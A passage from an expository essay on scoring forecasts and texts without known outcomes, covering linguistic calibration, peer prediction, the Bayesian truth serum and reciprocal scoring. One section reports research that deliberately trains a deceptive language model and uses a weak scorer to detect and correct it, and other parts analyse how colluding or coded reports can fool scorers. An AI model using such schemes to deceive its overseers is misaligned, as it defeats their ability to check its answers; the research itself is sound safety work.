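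Models also use the words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human meanings for 115 expressions and then calculated which values best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. The value for "almost certain" was 68%, compared with 92% for people, and for "very likely" it was 36%, compared with 85%. The value for "likely" was 0%, which suggests that some of the values rest on very few answers. But if the figure for "very likely" is roughly right, a reader who gives the phrase its human meaning has a Brier score about 0.24 worse than one who knows the model's record.

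### Training a model on its reader's score

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model in much this way. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its texts can make calibrated forecasts. They trained their writer, a small language model called Llama 2 7B, in two stages.

In the first stage, the small model, not yet fine-tuned, wrote several paragraphs in answer to the same request. A stronger model, Claude 2, summarised them in one paragraph and stated how confident the small model seemed in each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs made the same claim, the summary would give it about 90%. Band and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to write such summaries directly.

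In the second stage, Band and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and an automatic reader listed the possible answers to a question and gave each a probability based on the paragraph. The reward was the log score of the correct answer. The reader's probabilities didn't have to add up to one, so a paragraph that led it to give every answer 100% would have received a perfect score. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty of λ times the gap between the total and one, with λ greater than 1. Doubling every probability in an honest forecast then raises the log score by ln 2, or about 0.69, but adds a penalty of more than 1.

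The table compares the result with the same small model trained only to give correct answers. "Right" is how often the reader's top answer was correct, except for the biographies, where it is the share of correct claims.

| Test | Trained for correctness: right | Calibration error | Trained on the reader's score: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, model reader | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
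| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Science exams, model reader | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, model reader | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The improvement in calibration is large, and it extended from trivia to other subjects and from model readers to people. But the comparison overstates the method's advantage, because any sensible hedging would have improved on the first model. In every row, that model's calibration error is almost exactly its share of wrong answers, which means that readers treated its texts as certain. The summaries alone reduced the error on trivia to 0.17, and using the reader's score reduced it only from there to 0.11. Sampling eight paragraphs for each new question and having Claude 2 summarise them did about as well on trivia, though worse on the science exams (0.30).

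The experiment also avoided the hardest parts of reader-based scoring. Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew, so the readers were meant to take the text at its word. They acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, so readers seldom had to interpret a vague word. The questions were also easy to guess from the writing task. In one case, the model had to write about a well-known novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea, and the question asked for the novel's title. The model gave *Treasure Island* 75% and two other books most of the rest. It also wrote, "I am certain this classic tale has become beloved by generations of readers". No question covered that sentence, so the reward gave the model no reason to leave it out.

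*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on a simpler signal, whether a listener accepts or rejects its answer. The training treats accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, and accepting a wrong answer as the worst result. The model therefore scores best when the listener accepts only answers whose chance of being right is above some threshold higher than one half. As with other threshold rules, the listener learns little about how sure the model is. Still, after the training, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The model had learned to hedge when unsure and to sound authoritative when it was right.

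### Later versions

Some later work focuses on wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to pick hedges according to the average meanings people give them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) first corrects a model's confidence, then looks up suitable hedges in a lexicon and rewrites the answer with them. Several language models then read the answer to check how confident it sounds. Both methods could help an honest writer say what she means, but neither scores her text by what a reader predicts from it.

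*From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) also uses a reader model, but without a proper scoring rule. It rewards a long text for the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from it. This is the zero-one rule again, so the writer has no reason to express doubt, and some reason to leave it out if it might confuse the reader.

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measures how much readers' answers improve after reading a text, also by counting right answers instead of scoring probabilities. Thirty students answered six questions on each of 30 research topics before and after reading about that topic. The median gain was about 60 percentage points for news articles, about 50 for research paper abstracts, and much lower for posts on X.

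Soós and colleagues also tried to replace the students with a language model. When they only told it to answer like a student, it got far too many answers right and never chose "I do not know". Its answers were more realistic when it had to work from brief notes instead of the full text and give a probability for each option, but before reading, it still had more knowledge than the students did.

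An organiser can try the method on forecasts without waiting for outcomes by using past events, but the reader model's training data has to end before those events take place. A reader that learned about the events in training will predict the outcomes well whatever the text says, so the writer will get almost no reward for improving its forecasts.

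## Comparing a forecast with other forecasters' texts

A score that depends on the outcome can't be calculated until the outcome is known. An organiser who asks today whether a border dispute will become a war within thirty years may have to wait until 2056 to score a forecast of peace. Some questions, such as whether sanctions would have prevented a war, never get an answer. But an organiser can ask a reader to predict what another forecaster has written about the same question, which is available immediately.

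In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, which scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports. They designed it mainly for product ratings and academic reviews, which often have no objective outcome. They also mention outcomes that arrive too late to motivate anyone and outcomes that the raters can influence.

### A score from a colleague's report

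Suppose two analysts study the border dispute separately, and each concludes either that the risk of war is high or that it is low. Each analyst's private conclusion is her signal. The organiser knows from many similar disputes how often pairs of analysts reach each combination of conclusions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Second analyst: high | Second analyst: low |
|---|---|---|
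| First analyst: high | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| First analyst: low | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The scoring then works as follows:

1. Each analyst reports "high" or "low" without seeing the other's report.
2. The organiser turns the first analyst's report into a forecast of the second's. If the first says "high", the second has a 0.40/0.55 = 73% chance of saying "high" too. If the first says "low", that chance is 0.15/0.45 = 33%.
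3. The organiser scores this forecast against the second analyst's actual report, using a strictly proper rule such as the log score, and gives the first analyst the result.
4. The organiser scores the second analyst in the same way.

The table shows what the first analyst expects if the second is honest.

| First analyst's signal | Reports "high" | Reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.59 | −0.91 |
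| Low | −0.97 | −0.64 |

Honesty is better in both rows. After a high signal, the first analyst believes that her colleague will say "high" with probability 73%. A strictly proper rule gives that belief the best expected score. The organiser uses that belief if she reports "high", so she doesn't have to calculate anything herself.

Miller and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of signals, as long as different signals lead to different expectations about the other forecaster's report. But they prove only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each forecaster's best choice if the others are honest. When the organiser uses the Brier score to compare a forecast with the weather, honesty is the best choice whatever the other forecasters do, because their reports don't affect the weather.

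Paying people simply to agree would lead some of them to lie. In Miller and colleagues' example, 65% of raters have a good experience with a product. A rater who has a bad one still expects the next rater to have a good one with 54% probability, so she would claim to be satisfied. Under the log version of peer prediction, her expected score is −0.69 if she admits her bad experience and −0.75 if she hides it, so she does better by being honest. A forecaster who has found an unusual reason for pessimism is in a similar position. She expects most colleagues to be optimistic, and the organiser already allows for that in the calculation.

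The calculation has to match her beliefs, though. Suppose the first analyst has a high signal but knows that her colleague answers "low" for 90% of all disputes. The organiser doesn't know this and uses the original table. She expects a score of −1.20 from honestly answering "high" and −0.47 from answering "low", so she lies. Miller and colleagues compare this to the problem of "yes-men", employees who know what the boss thinks and report that instead of their own view. They suggest collecting the extra information separately so that the organiser can use it too. Other mechanisms ask forecasters to predict each other's answers.

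### Everyone says "high"

The two analysts can score higher by always saying "high" than by reporting honestly. The organiser then gives each "high" report a 73% chance, so each analyst scores ln 0.73 = −0.32, compared with an average of −0.61 if both are honest. Always saying "low" also scores higher than honesty, at −0.41.

These conventions are equilibria too. If the second analyst always says "high", the first analyst's expected score for saying "low" is −1.10, whatever her signal. Forecasters can sustain a convention without agreeing on it, as long as everyone expects the others to write the usual thing, such as "tensions will persist". Two language models trained on this score could come to follow such a convention too.

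Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. The organiser can wait until all the reports are in, then choose at random whose report to compare with whose. The organiser can also ask an outside expert to check suspicious patterns. With at least three raters, the organiser can subtract another rater's score from each rater's own, so that the payments add up to zero. If all raters say "high", each then gets −0.32 − (−0.32) = 0. Honest raters also average 0, so the group gains nothing by colluding. But once everyone is saying "high", a rater who breaks the convention still loses 0.78, so subtracting the scores doesn't bring raters back to honest reporting.

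### A language model as the predictor

An organiser can estimate the four probabilities for "high" and "low" from past cases, but nobody can make such a table for three-page reports. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, replace the table with a language model. They put the first reviewer's text into the prompt, ask for the second reviewer's text, and read off the probability that the model gives to what the second reviewer actually wrote. The first reviewer's score is

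ln P(second text, given the first text).

To reduce the effect of style, they first have a model rewrite both reviews in a standard format that keeps only the judgments. They also offer a version for models whose internal probabilities are hidden, which splits the second review into separate judgments, has GPT-4 rate from −3 to 3 how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each one, and adds up the ratings.

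With this score, a lazy analyst can earn credit by repeating what everybody knows. Suppose a public briefing reports that both countries have moved troops to the border. A model that hasn't seen the briefing might give a 20% chance that the second analyst mentions the troops, and an 80% chance after reading a first report that mentions them. If the second analyst does mention them, the first gains ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for copying a sentence from the briefing.

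Putting the briefing into the prompt as well fixes this. The model then gives the troops an 80% chance whether or not the first analyst repeats the news, so she gains nothing by repeating it. For academic reviews, Lu and colleagues use the paper's abstract as the public summary. A forecasting organiser could use the question's background and the day's main news stories, which would also remove the credit that OpenEP's grading gives for restating the background.

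The guarantee depends on the language model's accuracy. Lu and colleagues assume that, for every possible report, the model's predictions of the other report lose at most ε in expected log score compared with the true probabilities. (This loss is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Everyone must also know that the model is this accurate. If the second reviewer works hard and is honest, then:

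- no lie raises the first reviewer's expected score by more than ε
- a superficial review lowers it by at least the information about the second review that it misses, minus ε

A small ε is hard to achieve for long texts because errors add up across tokens. An average loss of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over a 200-token review. That is as large as the biggest score drop Lu and colleagues measured when they replaced human reviews with generated ones, so the guarantee could easily be useless in practice.

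Their experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, mainly Llama 2 70B to predict texts and GPT-4 to rewrite them. The data were 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, and 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They tested whether the score fell when they replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, deleted every second sentence, or deleted every second judgment. The average score fell in every test, although one version of the method did poorly on Yelp reviews with deleted judgments.

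They also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the average fall in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Replacement | Without the abstract | With the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 (19.3) | 9.2 (14.2) |
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 (20.5) | 5.4 (14.7) |

Including the abstract made the GPT-4 reviews easier to tell apart from the human ones, probably because the abstract already contained much of what was in the GPT-4 reviews. But single scores are noisy. Assuming the score differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did, the GPT-4 review would score higher than the human one about 44% of the time without the abstract and 36% of the time with it. An organiser would therefore have to average scores over many reports before rewarding or dismissing anyone. Lu and colleagues also assumed that the human reviews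 were better, and they didn't test reviews written to exploit the score.

### Training with a weak scorer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. For each pair of answers, a separate scoring model estimates how likely the second answer is, both with and without having seen the first. The first answer earns

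ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer).

An answer's total score is the sum of its scores against every other answer, across all the scoring models if there are several. As with rewarding a writer for her reader's improvement, the subtraction doesn't change which answer is best, but it means that an answer that gives the scorer no information scores zero.

The first theorem assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how honest answers relate to each other. It is then an equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and scorers to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as the differences are limited and the participants and scorers are large random samples from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium: no participant or scorer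 can gain more than a small amount by lying.

The second theorem needs very large samples, because the number of participants and scorers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For texts of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula requires at least 80,000 participants and as many scorers unless the tolerated gain from lying is very large. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't explain why the method works in experiments with a handful of models.

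In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then used peer prediction to compare answers from four copies of a Llama model of the same size, one of them instructed to deceive. SmolLM, a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers. They trained the deceptive model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one in 120,000 pairs, without checking any answers against the correct ones. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Using a model as a judge instead worked less well, whether the judge was SmolLM or a model with 7 billion parameters.

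The method also distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones well when the scorer was much weaker than the models it scored. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the scorer. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A clever juror can work out much of the case alone, but a weak one has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more harm.

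A stronger scorer can make peer prediction worse. The table shows the correlation between the scores and correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scorer or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
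| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low. The sign of the correlation still matters, and with the largest scorer it was negative, meaning that answers with higher peer prediction scores were more likely to be wrong. An organiser who has a judge about as capable as the forecasters would do better to use the judge than peer prediction.

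Results also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores by subject area, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about elections and diplomacy seem closer to the humanities and general knowledge.

### Scorers that adapt and scorers that don't

With the probabilities from the border dispute, two forecasters can outscore an honest pair by always saying "high", although the first theorem, under which no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, seems to rule this out. An honest pair averages 0.08 under Qiu and colleagues' formula. If both always say "high" and the scorer keeps using the original table, each scores ln(0.73/0.55) = 0.28.

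A note at the end of the proof explains that the theorem treats the scorers as players who adapt to what the participants do. A scorer who has noticed that everyone always says "high" expects "high" with certainty both before and after reading the first report, so the report scores zero.

| What both analysts do | Fixed scorer | Scorer that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.08 | 0.08 |
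| Always say "high" | 0.28 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of their signal | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a limit that applies even to a perfectly adaptive scorer. If both analysts say "low" when they mean "high" and "high" when they mean "low", the scorer learns the code and pays them as much as honest analysts, even though their reports would mislead anyone who took them literally. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that no equilibrium pays more than honesty.

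Adapting the scorer helps only with the subtracted term. Lu and colleagues' score has no such term, so an adaptive scorer would give the certain "high" ln 1 = 0, the best possible score, while honest analysts average −0.61.

Qiu and colleagues used a scorer that was somewhere between fixed and adaptive. They didn't train it, but its prompt included three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so it could have detected an obvious habit in those answers. They also collected all the answers before training began, so the models could not develop a convention over many rounds. In a longer training run, an operator would need to keep updating the scorer on the models' latest answers.

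In a separate test, some participants were deceptive from the start. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, a participant generally raised its score by switching to honest answers, even when most of the others were deceptive.

### Subtracting agreement on other questions

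A simpler correction needs no adaptive scorer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses it to decide which web pages a search engine should include in an AI-written summary. For each page, a language model drafts a summary of other pages and splits it into claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. A page gains a point when it takes the same side as another page on the same claim, and loses a point when its side on one claim matches the other page's side on a different claim.

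When two sources judge different claims, their agreement can't come from knowledge about a particular claim. The rate of this agreement measures how often they would agree just because both tend to say "true". The table applies the same idea to two analysts who report on many border disputes.

| What both analysts do | Agreement on the same dispute | Agreement on different disputes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
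| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always say "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "high" if the file number is odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but analysts can still be rewarded for following a shared rule that produces different answers for different disputes. In the last row, the analysts ignore all the evidence and score more than twice as much as honest ones. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, once you know whether a claim is true, you can't learn anything more about one source's position from another's.

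The correction was tested by adding four pages that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring rewarded these pages and ranked a page containing hidden instructions to the language model above the truthful ones. The corrected score gave the four pages almost no reward and ranked the reliable pages highest.

In the main experiments, each question came with five correct pages and two wrong ones, all written by a language model. Summaries made after removing the low-scoring pages contained the right answer 72% of the time on one set of questions and 77% on another. Ordinary summaries did so 25% and 16% of the time, and summaries limited to claims that most pages supported did so 39% and 38% of the time. These gains are large, but the pages suited the method because most were correct and the researchers had not designed the wrong ones to support each other.

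Jiang and colleagues also assume that all the claims used to score a page are equally likely to be true, whereas forecast events can differ in how likely they are. Suppose everyone considers the events in half of an organiser's questions nearly certain and those in the other half nearly impossible. Two forecasters who know only this would always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, for a score of 0.5. To avoid rewarding common knowledge, the organiser should compare questions with similar priors.

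### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards whatever helps to predict another text, whether that is shared knowledge or a shared mistake. If both analysts copy a popular website that rates each border dispute "high" or "low" by tossing a coin, each report fully predicts the other and scores ln 2 = 0.69 under Qiu and colleagues' formula, even with an adaptive scorer, compared with 0.08 for honest research in the earlier example. An organiser who knows about the website can include its ratings in the public summary, but a misconception that several language models absorbed from their training data is harder to find and list.

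Language models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more on wrong answers. In one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

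Confidence is not a reliable way to detect errors that forecasters share. In a small exploratory test of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two providers sometimes chose the same wrong answer and that both were confident in it.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but didn't test them separately.

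That correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who say 50% for every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, though neither has made a mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

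Using models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts on Metaculus questions. The best combinations mixed accurate models whose forecasts differed, and Grok 4 was especially useful because it resembled the others less. By contrast, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found almost no benefit when they looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

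p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors would raise this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 would raise it to 8.2%. Using one method of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, shared acceptance rose slightly. Choosing more accurate models mattered more than choosing models from different families.

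The two results are compatible because averaging probabilities can benefit from small differences between models, while peer prediction rewards agreement and requires that agreement to come from the truth.

Peer prediction also gives no reward for a discovery that nobody else has made. Suppose ten models forecast the next prime minister, and nine rely on an outdated article that favours A. The tenth finds a notice that A has withdrawn. A scorer who knows how few models find the notice still expects the others to write "A", so the discovery adds nothing to the tenth model's score. A less careful scorer might assume that the others have seen the notice too and lower the probability that they write "A" from 90% to 40%. The tenth model's score then falls by ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, even though it is right. Jiang and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because the claims used to score a page come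 only from other pages. This is a serious drawback if the organiser asks for free text to learn of possibilities that others have missed.

An organiser can find some shared mistakes without waiting for the outcome. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, with exactly one true claim in each pair. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they must have accepted the same false one. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and this check proved that at least 11% were. For the border dispute, the organiser could ask separately whether war will break out within thirty years and whether peace will last that long. But the check will miss a wrong prediction that both models share if each model's two answers are consistent.

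To catch consistent mistakes, the organiser needs some real outcomes. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the scorer by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. An organiser could mix thirty-year questions with ones that resolve in a few months, and use peer prediction only if its scores track accuracy on the short ones. Even then, models that make different mistakes about next month's events may all have learned to make the same mistakes about the 2050s.

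## Asking forecasters to predict what others will say

To use peer prediction on the border dispute, the organiser had to know how often pairs of analysts reach each combination of conclusions. For a new kind of question, nobody knows those frequencies. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets this information from the forecasters. Each gives her own answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, so a forecaster can do well with a view she expects most people to reject.

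### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Let fⱼ be the share of respondents who give answer j, and yⱼ one respondent's prediction of that share. The organiser combines everybody's predictions for answer j into their geometric mean, gⱼ, by averaging the logarithms and converting back. A respondent who gives answer k then scores

ln(fₖ/gₖ) + α Σⱼ fⱼ ln(yⱼ/fⱼ).

The first term, the information part, is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction part, is zero if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the weight α, which is 1 in the example below.

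Suppose a hundred analysts each say whether a border dispute will lead to war within thirty years. They all know that half of such disputes do, that 40% of analysts foresee a war that is coming, and that 10% predict a war that never comes. (These numbers are invented.) An analyst who foresees war therefore thinks it 80% likely and expects 34% of her colleagues to say "war". One who foresees peace gives war a 40% chance and expects 22% to say "war". If a war is in fact coming, the scores are:

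| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information part | Prediction part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| "Peace" | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

"War" scores better than "peace", even though fewer analysts say it, because it is more common than they predicted. The analysts can't know this in advance, so their incentives depend on the score they expect. An analyst who foresees war expects an information part of 0.17 from saying "war" and −0.12 from saying "peace", even though she thinks two thirds of her colleagues will say "peace". An analyst who foresees peace expects 0.02 from saying "peace" and −0.33 from saying "war".

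The method works because people treat their own conclusion as evidence about everyone else's. Those who expect war predict more "war" answers than the others do, so they expect the group to underestimate how common that answer will be. As in other forms of peer prediction, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that it is a forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest but may not be otherwise.

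The proof assumes that all respondents share a prior and that the group is large enough for one person's answer to barely change the share of respondents giving each answer. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, but the method can fail if respondents don't share it. Suppose one analyst learns that 60% of the group work for a defence ministry and always say "war", and that the other 40% always say "peace", while the group's predictions of these shares still average 26% for "war" and 73% for "peace". She then expects a score of ln(0.60/0.26) = 0.84 for answering "war" and −0.60 for answering "peace", whatever she believes about the dispute.

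### Training a language model with it

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a language model out of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. They gave a small model, SmolLM3-3B, true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question they sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They treated the 64 responses as the group of respondents and used each response's score as its reward, so they could train the model without knowing the correct answers.

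On the test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Forecasting models face similar pressure when a user obviously hopes that A will win.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory behind the truth serum. Another method, which rewards rarer answers more but doesn't ask for predictions, also reduced sycophancy, while a version of the truth serum designed for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers causes the improvement. In their own method, though, the benefit disappeared without the prediction part. In two runs, the model ended up giving the same answer every time, so all the rewards were zero and it had nothing more to learn from.

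Because the 64 responses come from one model, they also share its mistakes, which the method can't correct.

### When the answers are open-ended

The truth serum requires a fixed list of answers. If the analysts instead write how the dispute will end in their own words, they cannot predict a share for every possible text. Anyone who predicts a share of zero for an answer that somebody then writes gets minus infinity on the prediction part of the score.

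The information part has the opposite problem, because it rewards eccentric answers. Suppose one analyst in a hundred writes that a falling satellite will start the war, so her answer has a share of 1%. If the predictions for it average 0.01%, she earns ln 100 = 4.6, eleven times as much as "war" earned in the table, whether or not she believes it. An organiser can prevent this by dropping answers that only one person gives, but this also discards the answer of an analyst who has found something the others missed.

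The organiser also has to group the answers before counting them, and the grouping affects the scores. Suppose 30% of the analysts forecast a war over water and 10% forecast a war after a coup, while everyone expected 15% of the analysts to give each answer.

| Answer | Score if counted separately | Score if grouped as "war" |
|---|---|---|
| War over water | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| War after a coup | −0.41 | 0.29 |

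An analyst who foresees a coup would want to know how the organiser will group answers before she writes hers. The organiser must also group the predictions in exactly the same way as the answers. If a program counts "armed conflict" as "war" in the answers but not in the predictions, "war" will look surprisingly common on every question.

A language model can assign a probability to any text, as the scoring model does in Qiu and colleagues' method. But the probabilities then come from the model, so the organiser no longer learns what the group expected.

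### Picking the best answer without paying for honesty

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose an answer instead of scoring people. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. In the example, a majority vote gives "peace" whether or not a war is coming, but the rule gives the right answer in both cases. When a war is coming, 40% say "war", more than the average prediction of 27%, so the rule picks "war". When no war is coming, only 10% say "war", less than the average prediction of 23%, so the rule picks "peace".

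The rule still needs a list of options and a percentage for each. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced both with open questions, asking people for their own answer and for one or more specific answers others might give. The idea is that people who have thought harder about a problem can often foresee the common mistake, while people who make the mistake rarely foresee the right answer.

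The method merges equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "50%", and drops those that only one person or at most 3% of respondents give. It then counts how many people gave each combination of answer and guess about what others will say, and ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, people's guesses rank below their own answers. Specifically, it maximises the sum of the squared counts for combinations in which the guess ranks below the answer. If ten people answer X and guess that others will say Y, while only two answer Y and guess X, X ranks above Y.

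One question asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The method ranked the correct answer, 4, first, even though only 16 people gave it and 134 gave the obvious answer, 3. The table shows how often the top answer was right.

| Questions | Total | Ranking method | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
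| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| All | 152 | 134 | 116 |

These are large gains for one extra question, but all of these problems already had answers. In forecasting, the person who can predict the majority's view may simply be a contrarian. Someone with a pet theory about secret treaties knows what most analysts think, while most analysts have never heard of the theory. That difference would count as a sign of deeper thought under the ranking.

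Grouping answers that mean the same thing also takes a better method for full sentences than for "0.5" and "50%". When Kong and colleagues asked a class why bar chairs are high, they had to sort the replies by hand.

The method also gives people no reason to be honest. Participants received a flat payment except on the Go problems, where pay depended on accuracy, and Kong and colleagues leave incentives to future work. If an organiser paid people whose answer ranked first, a group of friends could all write the same odd answer and predict that everyone else would say "peace". People who care which answer wins can also manipulate the surprisingly popular rule by predicting a low share for their favourite.

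### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask each forecaster for a single forecast. They divide forecasters with strong track records into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, her best guess at its median should be her best guess at the truth.

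In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers offered one group prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, offered another group prizes for forecasts close to those of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and did not score a third group. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

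| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups did equally well on the middle forecast. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the measure in the second column, but that measure is improper. It adds the squared distances between the outcome and each of five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, so a forecaster would do best by giving her mean for all five. The group scored against outcomes gave narrower ranges on most questions, which may explain much of its lead.

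In the second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. Nobody could check these estimates directly. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, but agreement between teams doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In August 2020, the forecasters' median estimate for that year's deaths without any new policy was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000.

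Forecasters who are scored on predicting another team's median can gain by withholding what they know. Suppose a forecaster reads an untranslated article that raises her probability of war from 40% to 80%. If the other team misses the article, its median will stay at 40%, so she scores better by reporting 40% than 80%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance, the team misses it 61% of the time, and her best report under a squared penalty is about 56%.

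In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average. All seven said they used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

Reciprocal scoring needs numbers, so it can't score a scenario directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using it to evaluate long-range scenarios and how insightful explanations are. For example, a forecaster could predict the rating another group will give an explanation. But that would reward her for knowing the raters' tastes, including any preference for length or vivid detail.

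### Markets that settle on a later forecast

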